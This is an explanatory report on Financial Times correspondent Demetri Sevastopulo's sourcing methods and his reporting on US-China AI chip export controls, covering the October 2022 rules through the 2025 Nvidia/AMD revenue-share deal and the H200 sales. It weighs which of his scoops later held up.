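# Demetri Sevastopulo's Financial Times reporting on US-China AI chip controls and diplomacy

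## Who Sevastopulo is and how he gets his stories

Demetri Sevastopulo is an Irish journalist in Washington who covers US-China relations for the Financial Times (FT). Since 2022 his subjects have included American limits on the sale to China of AI chips, the processors built to train and run AI models, and the two governments' talks about the dangers of AI. Much of this reporting describes government decisions before they are announced, and much of it comes from unnamed sources, whose identities he knows but agrees not to publish. Readers cannot question these sources, but they can look at his record, the sources' reasons for talking, and what came out later.

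Sevastopulo grew up in Dublin, graduated from Trinity College there and took a master's degree in East Asian studies at Harvard, according to *Demetri Sevastopulo*, a profile from the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego. He also studied Chinese in Beijing and Japanese in Tokyo, where he began his career as a currency derivatives trader at Citibank. He then covered the Japanese economy for Bloomberg News, according to an older biography from the Society of Publishers in Asia, also titled *Demetri Sevastopulo*. At the FT, he covered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies for six years under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, then spent five years in Hong Kong as Asia news editor and South China correspondent. He was Washington bureau chief from 2015 to 2021, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and covered the Trump White House and two presidential elections.

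The FT created Sevastopulo's current job at his suggestion, he told Kaiser Kuo, host of the Sinica Podcast, in a May 2022 interview. The China Project published the transcript as *The scoop on U.S.-China relations*. An FT correspondent would normally move to another country after two elections, but he needed to stay in Washington for personal reasons. He proposed becoming a US-China correspondent who would follow China across the whole American government, from the Pentagon and the spy agencies to the trade negotiators. He argued that Beijing tends to look at the relationship as a whole and that a reporter could do the same. He started on 20 January 2021, the day Donald Trump left office. Kuo knew of no other reporter at a major outlet with that beat.

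### Export licences and official secrecy

Chip policy suits a reporter with that remit because no single department is responsible for it. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad, or require permission for it. The chip controls cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Congress gave the President broad authority over such exports, with no expiry date, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

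The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. A company must apply to BIS for an export licence to make a sale that the controls would otherwise block. Officials at other departments, especially Defense, help evaluate applications. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that nobody may sell controlled goods to without a licence.

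BIS publishes its rules, such as the chip rules of October 2022, but not its decisions on particular licences. The 2018 Act (available on GovInfo) requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence applications, licences and its rulings on them, unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that release would serve the national interest. The previous export law had a similar clause, and the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the secrecy of licence data under it in *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003). An application shows who is buying what and at what price, which a company has good reason to keep from its competitors.

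Congress has since gained limited access to the files. Trump signed a law on 19 August 2025 that requires the Commerce Secretary to report to Congress each year on licence applications, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 1316 Signed into Law* (2025). Each report must name the applicant and the recipient, describe the item, give the value of the sale and state whether BIS approved it. It need only cover recipients that are both in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, and on the Entity List or a companion list of military users. Export Compliance Daily (2025), a trade publication, said the first report was due in August 2026 and described worries that leaks would damage exporters' reputations.

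As a result, an applicant, its lawyers and officials in several departments may all know about a decision worth billions of dollars while the public knows nothing. Any of them may have reason to talk, such as a company that lost a sale or an official who was overruled. The revenue-share deal of August 2025, under which Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of revenue from certain chip sales in China, came from this closed system.

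### Old acquaintances and public testimony

When Kuo asked how he got so many leaks, Sevastopulo credited luck first, then his long experience in Washington. He had worked there for about 13 of the previous 20 years and had met many officials when they were young and unimportant. They rose, and he said that "as long as people trust you, they still talk to you." He also thought that officials had noticed the FT's decision to pay for a full-time US-China post and concluded that the paper was serious. In October 2021 he also sought new contacts by inviting readers on social media to reach him by encrypted email or Signal, in a post that the NZ Herald reproduced.

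Another story Sevastopulo was covering in May 2022 shows what sources may say when promised anonymity. President Joe Biden was about to launch the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, a trade initiative that offered Asian countries almost no new access to the American market. Allied governments were polite about it in public but dismissive in private, and one person in the region compared it to a fried egg without the yolk. A reporter who quoted only named sources would have missed this criticism. Biden had also hinted that he might lift some tariffs on Chinese goods, but Sevastopulo said he had held off writing about it because he was "not clear what the answer is."

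His account of the hypersonic weapon story illustrates the method. On 16 October 2021 the FT reported that China had sent a nuclear-capable glide vehicle around the world. Kuo credited the story to Sevastopulo and Kathrin Hille, a colleague in Taipei. A glide vehicle rides into space on a rocket, separates, and steers down to its target at more than five times the speed of sound. The flight mattered because a weapon on that path could reach the United States from the south, while American radar and missile defences mostly face north.

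After the first tip, Sevastopulo said, he went back through the speeches and congressional testimony of officials who would know, including the Secretary of the Air Force and the heads of Strategic Command and Northern Command. He found that parts of the story were already public. One official had mentioned a recent test of an advanced glide vehicle, and another had said that China might be able to send a weapon around the earth. He thought these officials were saying as much as the secrecy rules allowed. One likely example is a speech of 20 September 2021 in which Frank Kendall, the Air Force Secretary, warned of strikes from space. But *China Tested Hypersonic Capability, U.S. Says* (Bugos, 2021) reports that Kendall later denied hinting at anything and said he had been talking about what was feasible.

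Reading of this kind can show that a tip is plausible, but the FT depended on its sources for the date of the flight and the distance by which the vehicle missed. The FT first reported a single test in August, then revised its account within days to two tests, in July and August.

The follow-up also contained the best-known line of the affair, from a person who told the FT that the Chinese achievement appeared "to defy the laws of physics". Sevastopulo brought this up himself in the interview, misremembering it as part of the first story, and said that it "of course wasn't true". He explained that the Pentagon was surprised because the glide vehicle had fired a projectile of some kind while flying over the South China Sea, which American scientists did not know how to do. The FT quoted the person accurately, but the line expressed astonishment, and a reader who took it as a technical finding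 would have been wrong. The same caution applies to any vivid phrase from an unnamed source.

China's foreign ministry called the July launch a routine test of a reusable spacecraft. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, acknowledged a hypersonic test on television on 27 October 2021 and called it "very close" to a Sputnik moment, according to Axios' *Top general* (2021). The Department of Defense fully confirmed the test a year later in its annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2022). The department wrote that the vehicle flew about 40,000 kilometres around the world on 27 July 2021 and came close to its target without hitting it.

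So the main part of the story held up, but the projectile claim had weaker support. *Chinese Hypersonic Glider Said to Fire Projectile* (Bugos, 2022) recounts that the FT reported the projectile on 21 November 2021. The Pentagon's report added little about it, according to The War Zone's *More Details On China's Exotic Orbital Hypersonic Weapon Come To Light*. Sevastopulo considered the projectile the most important part of the story, yet the claim still rested mainly on sources he could not name. The Society of Publishers in Asia's *Awards Finalists* (2022) lists the FT's entry on the test as an honourable mention for its scoop award.

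### A story that officials wanted out

On Sunday 13 March 2022, less than three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, American officials told the FT that Moscow had asked China for military equipment. The FT had the news first, according to Axios' *Russia asks China for military and economic aid to help in Ukraine* (2022), and Kuo credited the story to Sevastopulo. One official said Washington was preparing to warn its allies because of signs that Beijing might help. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was to meet China's top foreign policy official, Yang Jiechi, in Rome the next day.

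Sevastopulo told Kuo he believed the administration had been planning to give the information to another American outlet. The FT learned of it "through different channels" and may have upset the plan. He thought the administration wanted to make the request public so that China would find it harder to agree and could not later pretend that nobody had noticed. He connected this to a wider change under Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, whose agencies had released intelligence about the Russian build-up before the invasion for much the same reason.

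The evidence here is thinner than in the hypersonic case. The Kremlin denied making any request, and the Chinese embassy in Washington said it had not heard of one. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that in the following days unnamed American officials also said China had signalled its willingness to help, which a Chinese spokesperson dismissed as disinformation. The Washington Post published the story on the same Sunday, in an article that Stars and Stripes (2022) carried. The Post's sources did not describe the weapons or say whether they knew how China had answered. If both newspapers heard the story from the same administration, the second report confirms only that officials were saying it.

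### Whose purposes a leak serves

The main objection to this kind of journalism is that officials leak to serve their own ends, and a reporter who prints what they offer helps them. Sevastopulo acknowledges that officials have such motives. He said of the Russian request that the administration either wanted the information out or was happy that reporters were chasing it. He said of the hypersonic test that many people, certainly in the United States and possibly beyond, had "a vested interest" in publicity.

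He argues in his defence that the public ends up better informed. He described two schools of thought inside the national security establishment. One holds that disclosure is dangerous because it shows China how much the United States can see. The other favours more openness about what China can do, and by his account his sources for the hypersonic story took risks because they held this view. In the Russian case he could add that the FT had found the story independently, which gave the paper some say over the timing but did not change who stood to gain.

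The defence answers the charge that he prints falsehoods better than the charge that his stories are selective. An official who wants a bigger military budget has good reason to pass on news of a Chinese success and little reason to pass on news of a failure. Within days of the first hypersonic story, Senator Lindsey Graham had asked for a briefing and raised the possibility of new military spending. Sevastopulo recalled people telling him that the story was a welcome wake-up call that might push Congress and the Pentagon to catch up. He took this as a compliment, though a critic could cite it as proof of the selectivity charge. The leak established that the flight took place, but weapons experts disputed Milley's Sputnik comparison, and one, Joshua Pollack, called the technology "old hat" for the United States.

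Government officials also speak anonymously in background briefings, where they explain a policy to reporters who may quote but not identify them. Their motive is easier to see there, since the government called the meeting. Reporters can also face pressure from outside government. Sevastopulo said that when he quoted somebody who was not hawkish enough on China, he got text messages asking why, and that when he quoted people close to Trump, the other side complained. He thought there was a good deal of self-censorship in Washington's debate about China, and that it was bad for policy.

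Sevastopulo's view of China falls between two he hears in Washington, that the country is an indestructible giant and that it only copies and steals. He told Kuo that China takes a great deal of intellectual property and many weapons designs but also innovates, and that it had been well ahead of the United States in financial technology. China's ability to innovate matters for chip controls, which make most sense if China needs American technology and cannot soon replace it.

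He has published few opinions on AI itself. He is a news reporter, and in *About me* he describes his Substack newsletter as a place for his photographs, notices of events and links to his FT stories. In the Sinica interview in May 2022, five months before the chip rules, he discussed hypersonic weapons and quantum computing but not AI. He did say that Biden's officials were most divided over trade and technology. Some wanted to help American companies sell in China, while others wanted to stop them supplying anything the Chinese military might use, and companies were lobbying against too hard a line.

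## Advance reports on Biden's chip controls, 2022 to 2025

When Sevastopulo described these divisions in May 2022, Biden had already privately approved the chip controls. The Wire China, a magazine that interviewed more than two dozen current and former officials in 2025, traces the plan to researchers who had studied China's dependence on American chip technology before joining the White House staff. They considered a lead in AI vital to national security, and they wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, a powerful new AI chip that Nvidia was about to mass-produce. In August officials privately told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell the H100 and the older A100 in China. On 16 September Jake Sullivan said publicly that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as semiconductors.

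Reuters reported in September that the Commerce Department would broaden its curbs on AI chips and chipmaking tools the following month, in a story the Inquirer ran under the headline *Biden to hit China with broader curbs on U.S. chip, tool exports*. The new rules would build on letters the department had sent to the American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials. The companies had publicly acknowledged the letters.

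### The story of 4 October 2022

The FT published its advance report, "US set to impose sweeping export controls to rein in Chinese chipmakers", on 4 October. Google News lists Sevastopulo, Kathrin Hille and Richard Waters as its authors. The same listing dates Washington Post and New York Times stories about the plan to 3 October, a day earlier, so the FT report matters mainly for its details.

The Financial Times (2022) attributed the plan to "several people familiar with the situation", a phrase that could cover officials, lobbyists or congressional staff. Only one person said there would be two rules, and only two said the United States would set a threshold of 14 nanometres. BIS published the rules three days later, so readers could soon check these claims.

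The person who spoke of two rules was right. BIS announced both on 7 October in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). One dealt with chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools, and the other with foreign governments that obstruct American checks on where exported goods end up. The FT described the second rule as a warning that uncooperative companies would go on the Entity List. That was roughly correct, but if a government holds up a check for 60 days, the company first goes on a separate "Unverified List". A further 60-day process can then move it to the Entity List.

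The FT's story correctly described the aim of the controls on advanced chips, but its 14-nanometre threshold was misleading. Nanometre figures name generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller is more advanced. The FT's sources said the threshold would stop exports of leading-edge chip technology. BIS used it to identify Chinese factories that could no longer freely buy American equipment. It judged AI chips by their performance, so readers could not have worked out from the FT's story which Nvidia products China could still buy. According to *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, the controls covered chips that could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data-exchange requirement limited the controls to chips built to work together in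 the data centres that train large AI models, and excluded the chips in games consoles.

The FT correctly reported that the controls would cover chipmaking tools, and it named SMIC, YMTC and ChangXin Memory as Chinese manufacturers that would suffer. The last two make memory chips. The story did not include the thresholds that BIS set for these chips: 18 nanometres or less for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and 128 layers or more for NAND, which stores data. It also did not explain that BIS would refuse most licences for advanced factories owned by Chinese companies but consider licences for foreign-owned ones case by case. BIS also restricted the parts that China would need to build its own tools.

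The story was also right that Washington would use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. The first Trump administration had used it to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, from selling freely to Huawei. The FT summarised the rule as a ban on unlicensed sales of products that use American technology. The legal text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), is more specific, with separate versions for advanced chips, supercomputers and 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. Under it, a Chinese company that has used certain American software to design an advanced chip also needs an American licence to send the design abroad for manufacture.

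The story's largest omission was the published rule's requirement that "U.S. persons" get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. A reprint of the story by Beacon Global Strategies, a consultancy whose managing partner the FT quoted, does not mention any limits on American citizens, though it may be abridged. *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) notes that the term "U.S. persons" includes green card holders as well as citizens. Earlier controls of this kind generally applied only to people who knew that their work served a forbidden purpose, but the new rule required them to get a licence even if they could not tell whether it did.

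These limits took effect on 12 October, five days after the announcement. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, told its American employees to stop dealing with Chinese customers until it understood the rule, according to *United States tightens rules on semiconductor exports to China* (2022) from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

An extract dated 9 October from Hille and Sevastopulo's follow-up, *US Hits China with Sweeping Tech Export Controls* (2022), describes a ban on "any kind of direct or indirect support" by Americans for chip factories in China. This description was too broad, since the rule covered only factories that made advanced chips and allowed people to apply for licences, but ASML's order suggests that companies were also unsure how far the rule went. The follow-up also reported that the US had added YMTC and 30 other Chinese entities to the Unverified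 List, which matches the 31 that BIS announced.

Only the legal text could show details that depended on definitions and official estimates. BIS expected its new chip controls to produce about 1,600 more licence applications a year. It defined a supercomputer by both its speed and the space it occupies. It put the controls on chipmaking tools into force before inviting public comment, saying they were urgent.

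### Why the rule covered all of China

The FT's advance report said the controls were meant to keep American technology out of Chinese military programmes, including quantum computing and hypersonic weapons. BIS gave the same reason and also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens. Neither purpose alone explains why an internet company in Shanghai should be unable to buy an AI chip.

CSIS attributes this to the failure of narrower controls. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to military supercomputer centres such as China's National University of Defense Technology. The university obtained them through shell companies and went on building some of the world's leading supercomputers. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which is meant to give the armed forces the best civilian technology. American officials concluded that they could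 not keep AI chips from China's military while selling them to other Chinese buyers.

If Washington had banned only the chips, Chinese designers would have gained the customers that Nvidia lost. So the rule also made it hard for those designers to have advanced chips manufactured abroad, for Chinese factories to buy chipmaking machines, and for Chinese toolmakers to get parts to build their own. CSIS described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill".

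Hille and Sevastopulo's follow-up came closer to this reading than the advance report had. It quoted Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, who said the strategy was to deny China the ability to build its own semiconductor industry. That is a much larger aim than keeping chips out of missiles. Gordon's *U.S. aims to cripple China's ability to make advanced chips* (2022) reported that shares in SMIC fell on the first Monday after the announcement.

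### Allies, Micron and Huawei

The United States imposed its chip controls before its allies agreed to do the same. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could have taken over the sales that American companies gave up, a risk that CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* called "a major diplomatic gamble". On 27 January 2023, the two governments agreed to join but did not announce it. Bloomberg broke the news, according to The China Project's *Japan and the Netherlands join U.S. chip curbs to China*, and the FT and the New York Times also reported it. Both countries tightened their controls, but The Wire China found that they never went as far as Washington wanted.

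In late April 2023, after China had opened a security review of the American memory chip maker Micron, the FT reported that the White House had asked South Korea to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to fill the gap if China banned Micron's products. The FT cited four people familiar with the talks between the White House and the South Korean president's office. Today in the Markets' repost of the article, *US urges South Korea not to fill China shortfalls*, has no byline at the top but ends with an invitation to follow Sevastopulo on Twitter, which suggests he was an author.

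The White House declined to discuss specifics and did not deny the story. SK Hynix said it had received no request from its own government, which does not contradict a report that Washington had approached Seoul. The FT noted that the Americans had some leverage because both companies needed waivers from the October 2022 controls for their factories in China, which were due for renewal later that year.

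China barred Micron from its critical infrastructure in May. Officials in Seoul then said that South Korean companies would decide for themselves, according to a later FT report relayed by the blog Awesome Capital in *South Korea Says Its Chipmakers Can Fill Void After China Bans Micron* (2023). One official spoke of "what the US tells us to do or not to do", which is consistent with the original story but doesn't confirm it. The FT may have overstated what Micron stood to lose. It reported that mainland China and Hong Kong accounted for 25% of the company's revenue, while Hwang's *Samsung, SK Hynix face collateral damage from Micron chip ban* gave 16.2%.

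The next big change to the chip controls came on 17 October 2023. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 rule by designing the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips that fell just below the limits, and Chinese companies had rushed to buy them. The FT reported the change on the day it was announced, rather than in advance, in *US tightens rules on AI chip sales to China*. A copy of the story has no byline. One unnamed official said the update would stop sales of the A800 and H800, and another said the drafters had studied how companies were working around the rules.

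The story clearly explained the new test, in which BIS dropped the limit on how fast chips exchange data and introduced "performance density", which is computing speed divided by the area of the chip. BIS barred sales of data-centre chips that reached 300 trillion operations a second, whatever their density. It also barred chips with at least half that speed if their density was at least 370 billion operations a second per square millimetre. Companies could sell less dense chips in this speed range after notifying the government.

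The officials did not tell the FT about an argument inside the administration. They were explaining a finished policy and had little reason to describe the options they had rejected. The Wire China later reported, citing one person, that the Commerce Department had wanted to let Nvidia keep selling a chip roughly equal to the A800, but three other agencies and the White House refused.

The Huawei story of 7 May 2024 has the strongest confirmation of any here. The FT reported that the Commerce Department had withdrawn licences that let Intel and Qualcomm supply chips for Huawei's laptops and phones. A copy of the article credits Ryan McMorrow in Beijing with additional reporting but does not name the main author. People familiar with the matter identified the two companies. The department confirmed that it had revoked "certain licences" but would not say whose, because the law keeps licence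 decisions secret. Clarke's *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei* reports that both companies disclosed the revocations in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Qualcomm's shares fell only 0.9% on the day, according to Fortune (2024).

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS released another rule, which extended controls on AI chips to most of the world, with exceptions for friendly countries. Bloomberg's *Biden to further limit Nvidia AI chip exports in final push* (Hawkins and Leonard, 2025) reported the plan in advance, and there is no known equivalent by Sevastopulo. Sullivan said the rule would make it harder for China to get around the controls by smuggling chips or using chips abroad remotely, according to Fortune's *Biden administration announces more AI chip export restrictions* (2025).

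Export Compliance Daily reported that Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret, while Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo replied that they had "taken pains" to consult the industry. BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

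### Whose arguments the stories carry

The FT's stories give in some detail the case for the controls, which is that AI chips and supercomputers help China's armed forces, that companies will exploit any limit that isn't updated, and that licences for Huawei strengthen a company that American officials link to espionage. Huawei denies the charge.

Most objections to the controls come from companies and concern money. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the FT in 2023 that the controls had left the company with "hands tied behind our back", and he argued that further limits would leave American chipmakers with less to invest. A more serious objection is that the controls may speed up the growth of the Chinese industry they are meant to hold back. The Huawei story contains evidence for this, since the company had released a phone with an advanced chip that surprised experts. The FT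 cited the phone to explain why Washington was alarmed and wanted to be tougher, but a critic could cite it to argue that the controls were failing.

The reports present chip companies' views fairly when the companies are willing to talk. Nvidia, Intel and ASML all commented in the October 2023 story, while Intel and Qualcomm declined to comment on the Huawei licences. Chinese companies appeared in a separate FT article that week, reposted by Today in the Markets as *Tightened US rules throttle Alibaba and Baidu's AI chip development*. It drew on four people close to the two companies' chip projects and quoted a consultant in Beijing, who called the new rules "an existential challenge" to China's efforts to catch up in AI.

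Chinese officials get much less space than American ones. The reprint of the 4 October story quotes two Washington consultants and nobody from China. In the Micron story, Beijing's view comes from one unnamed person who had recently met officials there. The October 2023 story reports in a single sentence that China had "slammed" the controls, but doesn't explain why. China's foreign ministry had already said in January 2023 that the controls could destabilise global supply chains (TechNode, 2023).

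The Huawei story does better, quoting China's commerce ministry at some length, including its complaint that withdrawing the licences contradicted Washington's claim to define national security precisely. This was a reasonable point to raise about chips for laptops and phones, but the FT reported no American answer.

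## Reports on Trump's chip policy: confirmed, unconfirmed and denied

Biden's officials tightened the chip controls step by step. Trump tightened them again in April 2025, relaxed them that summer and then asked for a share of the proceeds from chip sales. The FT reported several of these moves before the government announced them. The news agencies and websites that repeated the stories credited the newspaper but not its reporters, so their accounts do not show which stories Sevastopulo wrote.

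Much of the dispute concerned two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308. The companies developed both for Chinese customers after the 2023 rules blocked sales of their better products, according to City AM's *Nvidia and AMD to pay US 15 per cent cut*. Nvidia limited the H20's performance to meet those rules but gave it fast connections to other chips. Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, reported concern that buyers could use it in supercomputers.

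On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need an export licence to sell the H20 in China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast it moves data in and out of memory) or the speed of its connections to other chips. When Nvidia disclosed this six days later, its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading and AMD's fell 7.6%, according to Fortune (2025).

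Trump changed his mind after Jensen Huang lobbied him directly. City AM dates the reversal to June, but Nvidia and AMD announced it in July. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked it to a trade agreement with China on rare earth magnets. Huang met Trump at the White House on 6 August, and the FT reported that the Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences two days later. Fortune (2025) later dated the first licences to July, but Nvidia dates them to August in its filings, as the FT did.

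### The revenue-share deal

On Sunday 10 August the FT reported that Nvidia and AMD had agreed to the 15% revenue share. A US official gave the paper the terms for both companies, according to The Japan Times. According to Capital Brief's *Trump administration to take 15% of Nvidia and AMD China chip revenues*, the FT also reported that the payment was a condition of the licences and that the administration had not decided how to use the money. Export control experts told the FT they knew of no precedent.

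That evening, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported the same terms in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*, citing a person who had spoken to Bloomberg. An official then confirmed them to the Associated Press (*Nvidia, AMD to pay 15% of China chip sale revenue*, 2025). These unnamed people might all have been repeating one internal account, but on Monday Trump described the deal himself, saying he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down to 15%.

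The evidence for AMD's part of the deal was weaker. Trump did not mention the company at his news conference, as Ruwitch (2025) noted in *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*, and AMD did not answer reporters' questions. Nvidia told the FT only that it followed US export rules, and a spokesperson would not confirm the 15% figure to NPR. In its filings, Nvidia has never said it "agreed" to the deal, the word the FT used. It wrote in May 2026 that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% or more.

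The legal objection is that the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In Fortune's *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025), Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, said that officials could call the payment a fee, but that 15% of sales revenue was about as standard a tax as there is. He did not expect the arrangement to last. The article also quotes Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, who called the deal "a dangerous misuse of export controls".

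Krishnamoorthi's complaint was about security as well as law. The government had stopped H20 sales in April on national security grounds, and a payment to the Treasury does not make a chip less useful to China's armed forces. If the chip was harmless, the government had no security reason to require a licence. Scissors compared taking money for such a risk to cutting the defence budget.

Trump answered that the H20 was "obsolete" and that China already had something like it. This addresses the security objection but makes the April halt harder to explain. It does not address the legal objection, and Ruwitch found it unclear what authority the President was relying on. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump also suggested he might allow a weakened version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip in return for 30% to 50% of sales, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the deal as a model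 for other companies.

Nvidia (2025) reported in May that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, before the licence requirement stopped sales. The government's 15% share of that would have been $690 million, or nearly $1.1 billion with the additional $2.5 billion of H20s that Nvidia could not ship that quarter. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China* (2025) cited a New York Times estimate that the deal could raise more than $2 billion. To raise that much, Nvidia and AMD would have had to sell more than $13 billion of chips.

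There is no public evidence that Nvidia paid. In a late August 2025 filing quoted by Capital Brief, the company reported that it had not shipped any H20s under the new licences or earned any revenue from them. Colette Kress, then its chief financial officer, said the government had not published a regulation requiring the payment, and there was still none by May 2026. Nvidia also warned investors that a demand for a percentage could lead to litigation. The FT had accurately reported the deal, which Trump boasted about, but it would produce no money until customers in China received the chips.

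### The reported freeze on new controls

On 28 July, two weeks before the revenue-share story, the FT reported that BIS had been told in recent months to avoid tough moves against China, in order to protect trade talks and help Trump secure a meeting with President Xi Jinping that year. The FT cited eight people, including current and former US officials, according to OODA Loop's *Donald Trump freezes export controls to secure trade deal with China*. Some officials argued that Washington had little choice, because China could cut off supplies of rare earths and magnets.

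The Star's *Trump pauses export controls to bolster China trade deal, FT says* reports that Reuters could not immediately verify the story, and that the White House and the Commerce Department did not reply to its questions. This is weak evidence against the story because Reuters asked outside business hours. The FT also reported that 20 security experts and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, were writing to Lutnick to oppose the H20 sales. Their letter is evidence that the policy worried people who knew the system well, but not that anyone had given BIS an order.

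Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, but OODA Loop's summary leaves open who gave the instruction and whether it was in writing. The FT's description could fit either an informal request that officials be careful or a formal ban on new rules.

BIS's conduct before the story suggests that any freeze was recent. In the spring, after China kept its curbs on critical minerals in place, the administration blocked shipments of chip-design software, aircraft goods and other products, according to Pakistan Today's *US, China reach deal to ease export curbs, keep tariff truce alive*. The law firm HSF Kramer quotes Lutnick as saying on 27 June that the United States would "take down our countermeasures" if China lifted its own restrictions. An instruction to go easy on China would make most sense from about then.

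BIS's later actions support part of the story. It issued the H20 licences in August, which is consistent with such an instruction. In late September, however, it extended its licence requirements to companies majority-owned by firms on its lists, which affected many Chinese subsidiaries. China announced sweeping export controls of its own on 9 October. Trump and Xi then met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to what Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* describes as a tentative pause. The US suspended the ownership rule and China suspended its October controls, including those on rare earths, according to Baker McKenzie, another law firm.

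The September rule is hard to reconcile with a complete freeze. But the administration did give up a significant export control to preserve a trade deal, and the Chinese retaliation that officials had described to the FT as a threat in July came within three months. These events therefore support the reported motive more than the reported instruction, which no official has publicly confirmed.

### The Alibaba memo

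Two weeks after the Busan meeting, the FT published a story based on a White House national security memo it had been given about Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and AI company. According to the memo, Alibaba gave technical support to Chinese military "operations" against targets in the United States and passed customers' data, including IP addresses and payment records, to the Chinese authorities and the People's Liberation Army, as Channels TV's *Alibaba Denies Report It Helps China's Military Target US* recounts.

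The memo included declassified top-secret intelligence, according to The Standard's *White House says Alibaba is helping Chinese military target US FT reports*. But it did not specify what the Chinese military was allegedly targeting, as Bloomberg Law's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) noted. The FT said it could not independently verify the claims. The FT did not publish the full memo, and it was unclear when the White House had issued it, according to CNBC's *Alibaba is helping Chinese military to target U.S., White House memo claims*.

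A leaked document is better evidence of the government's view than an unnamed official's word. It does not show that the view is correct, and in this case nobody outside the government could examine the underlying intelligence. The FT stood by its reporting on the memo's existence and contents. The White House did not respond to CNBC's request for comment.

Alibaba called the claims "completely false" and the memo a "malicious PR operation" by a "rogue voice" who wanted to undermine Trump's trade deal. The timing makes that motive plausible, but a leaker who disliked the deal could still have passed on a genuine memo with accurate claims. The Chinese embassy's denial was narrower and did not address the alleged military support. Its spokesman, Liu Pengyu, said China would never require companies to collect or provide data held abroad in violation of local laws.

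On 17 November John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, used the FT's unproven story about Alibaba to renew his case against the company's access to American markets, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2025). He had already called in May for American stock exchanges to delist Alibaba. His committee described the FT story as "detailing how Alibaba works with China's military", as if the paper had established the claims.

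In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its list of Chinese military companies, which are barred from American defence contracts. (The list is separate from the Commerce Department's Entity List.) The Pentagon said that Alibaba contributed to China's defence industrial base because of its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, as OPB's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD as aiding Chinese* (2026) reports. That reason differs from the memo's claims, so the listing does not confirm them.

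The law behind the Pentagon's list covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry as well as those the military controls, so a company can qualify without spying or helping with attacks. The Pentagon listed the carmaker BYD and the search company Baidu at the same time and cited their links to the same ministry. Alibaba denied being a military company. The government may be keeping better evidence secret, but the listing adds no support for the memo's claims about customer data or operations against American targets.

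### The H200 and China's refusal to buy

On 13 January 2026 the Trump administration formally opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, a far more capable chip than the H20. BIS replaced its presumption that it would refuse licences with a case-by-case review. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. Trump had defended the H20 as an obsolete chip, but that defence would be harder to make for the H200, which is still well suited to training large AI models.

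Under BIS's conditions, total shipments to China may not exceed 50% of those to American users, and sellers must certify that the exports will not materially delay American orders. Sellers must also identify who will use the chips, including remote users. Some researchers estimated that China could buy just under a million H200s under these terms, more than twice the number of comparable chips that its own factories were likely to make that year. Tang and Tran doubted that the United States could check how buyers used the chips once they were in China.

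The government also found another way to take a share of the revenue from H200 sales to China. Each chip must be tested in a US laboratory before it goes to China, and it incurs a 25% tariff when it enters the country. Because the tariff is a tax on imports, it may avoid the constitutional objection to the 15% deal, though Nvidia has warned investors that it could still face litigation.

The tariff has had few sales to apply to. By mid-May 2026, when Huang had just joined Trump's trip to Beijing, Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China, according to Semafor. BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026).

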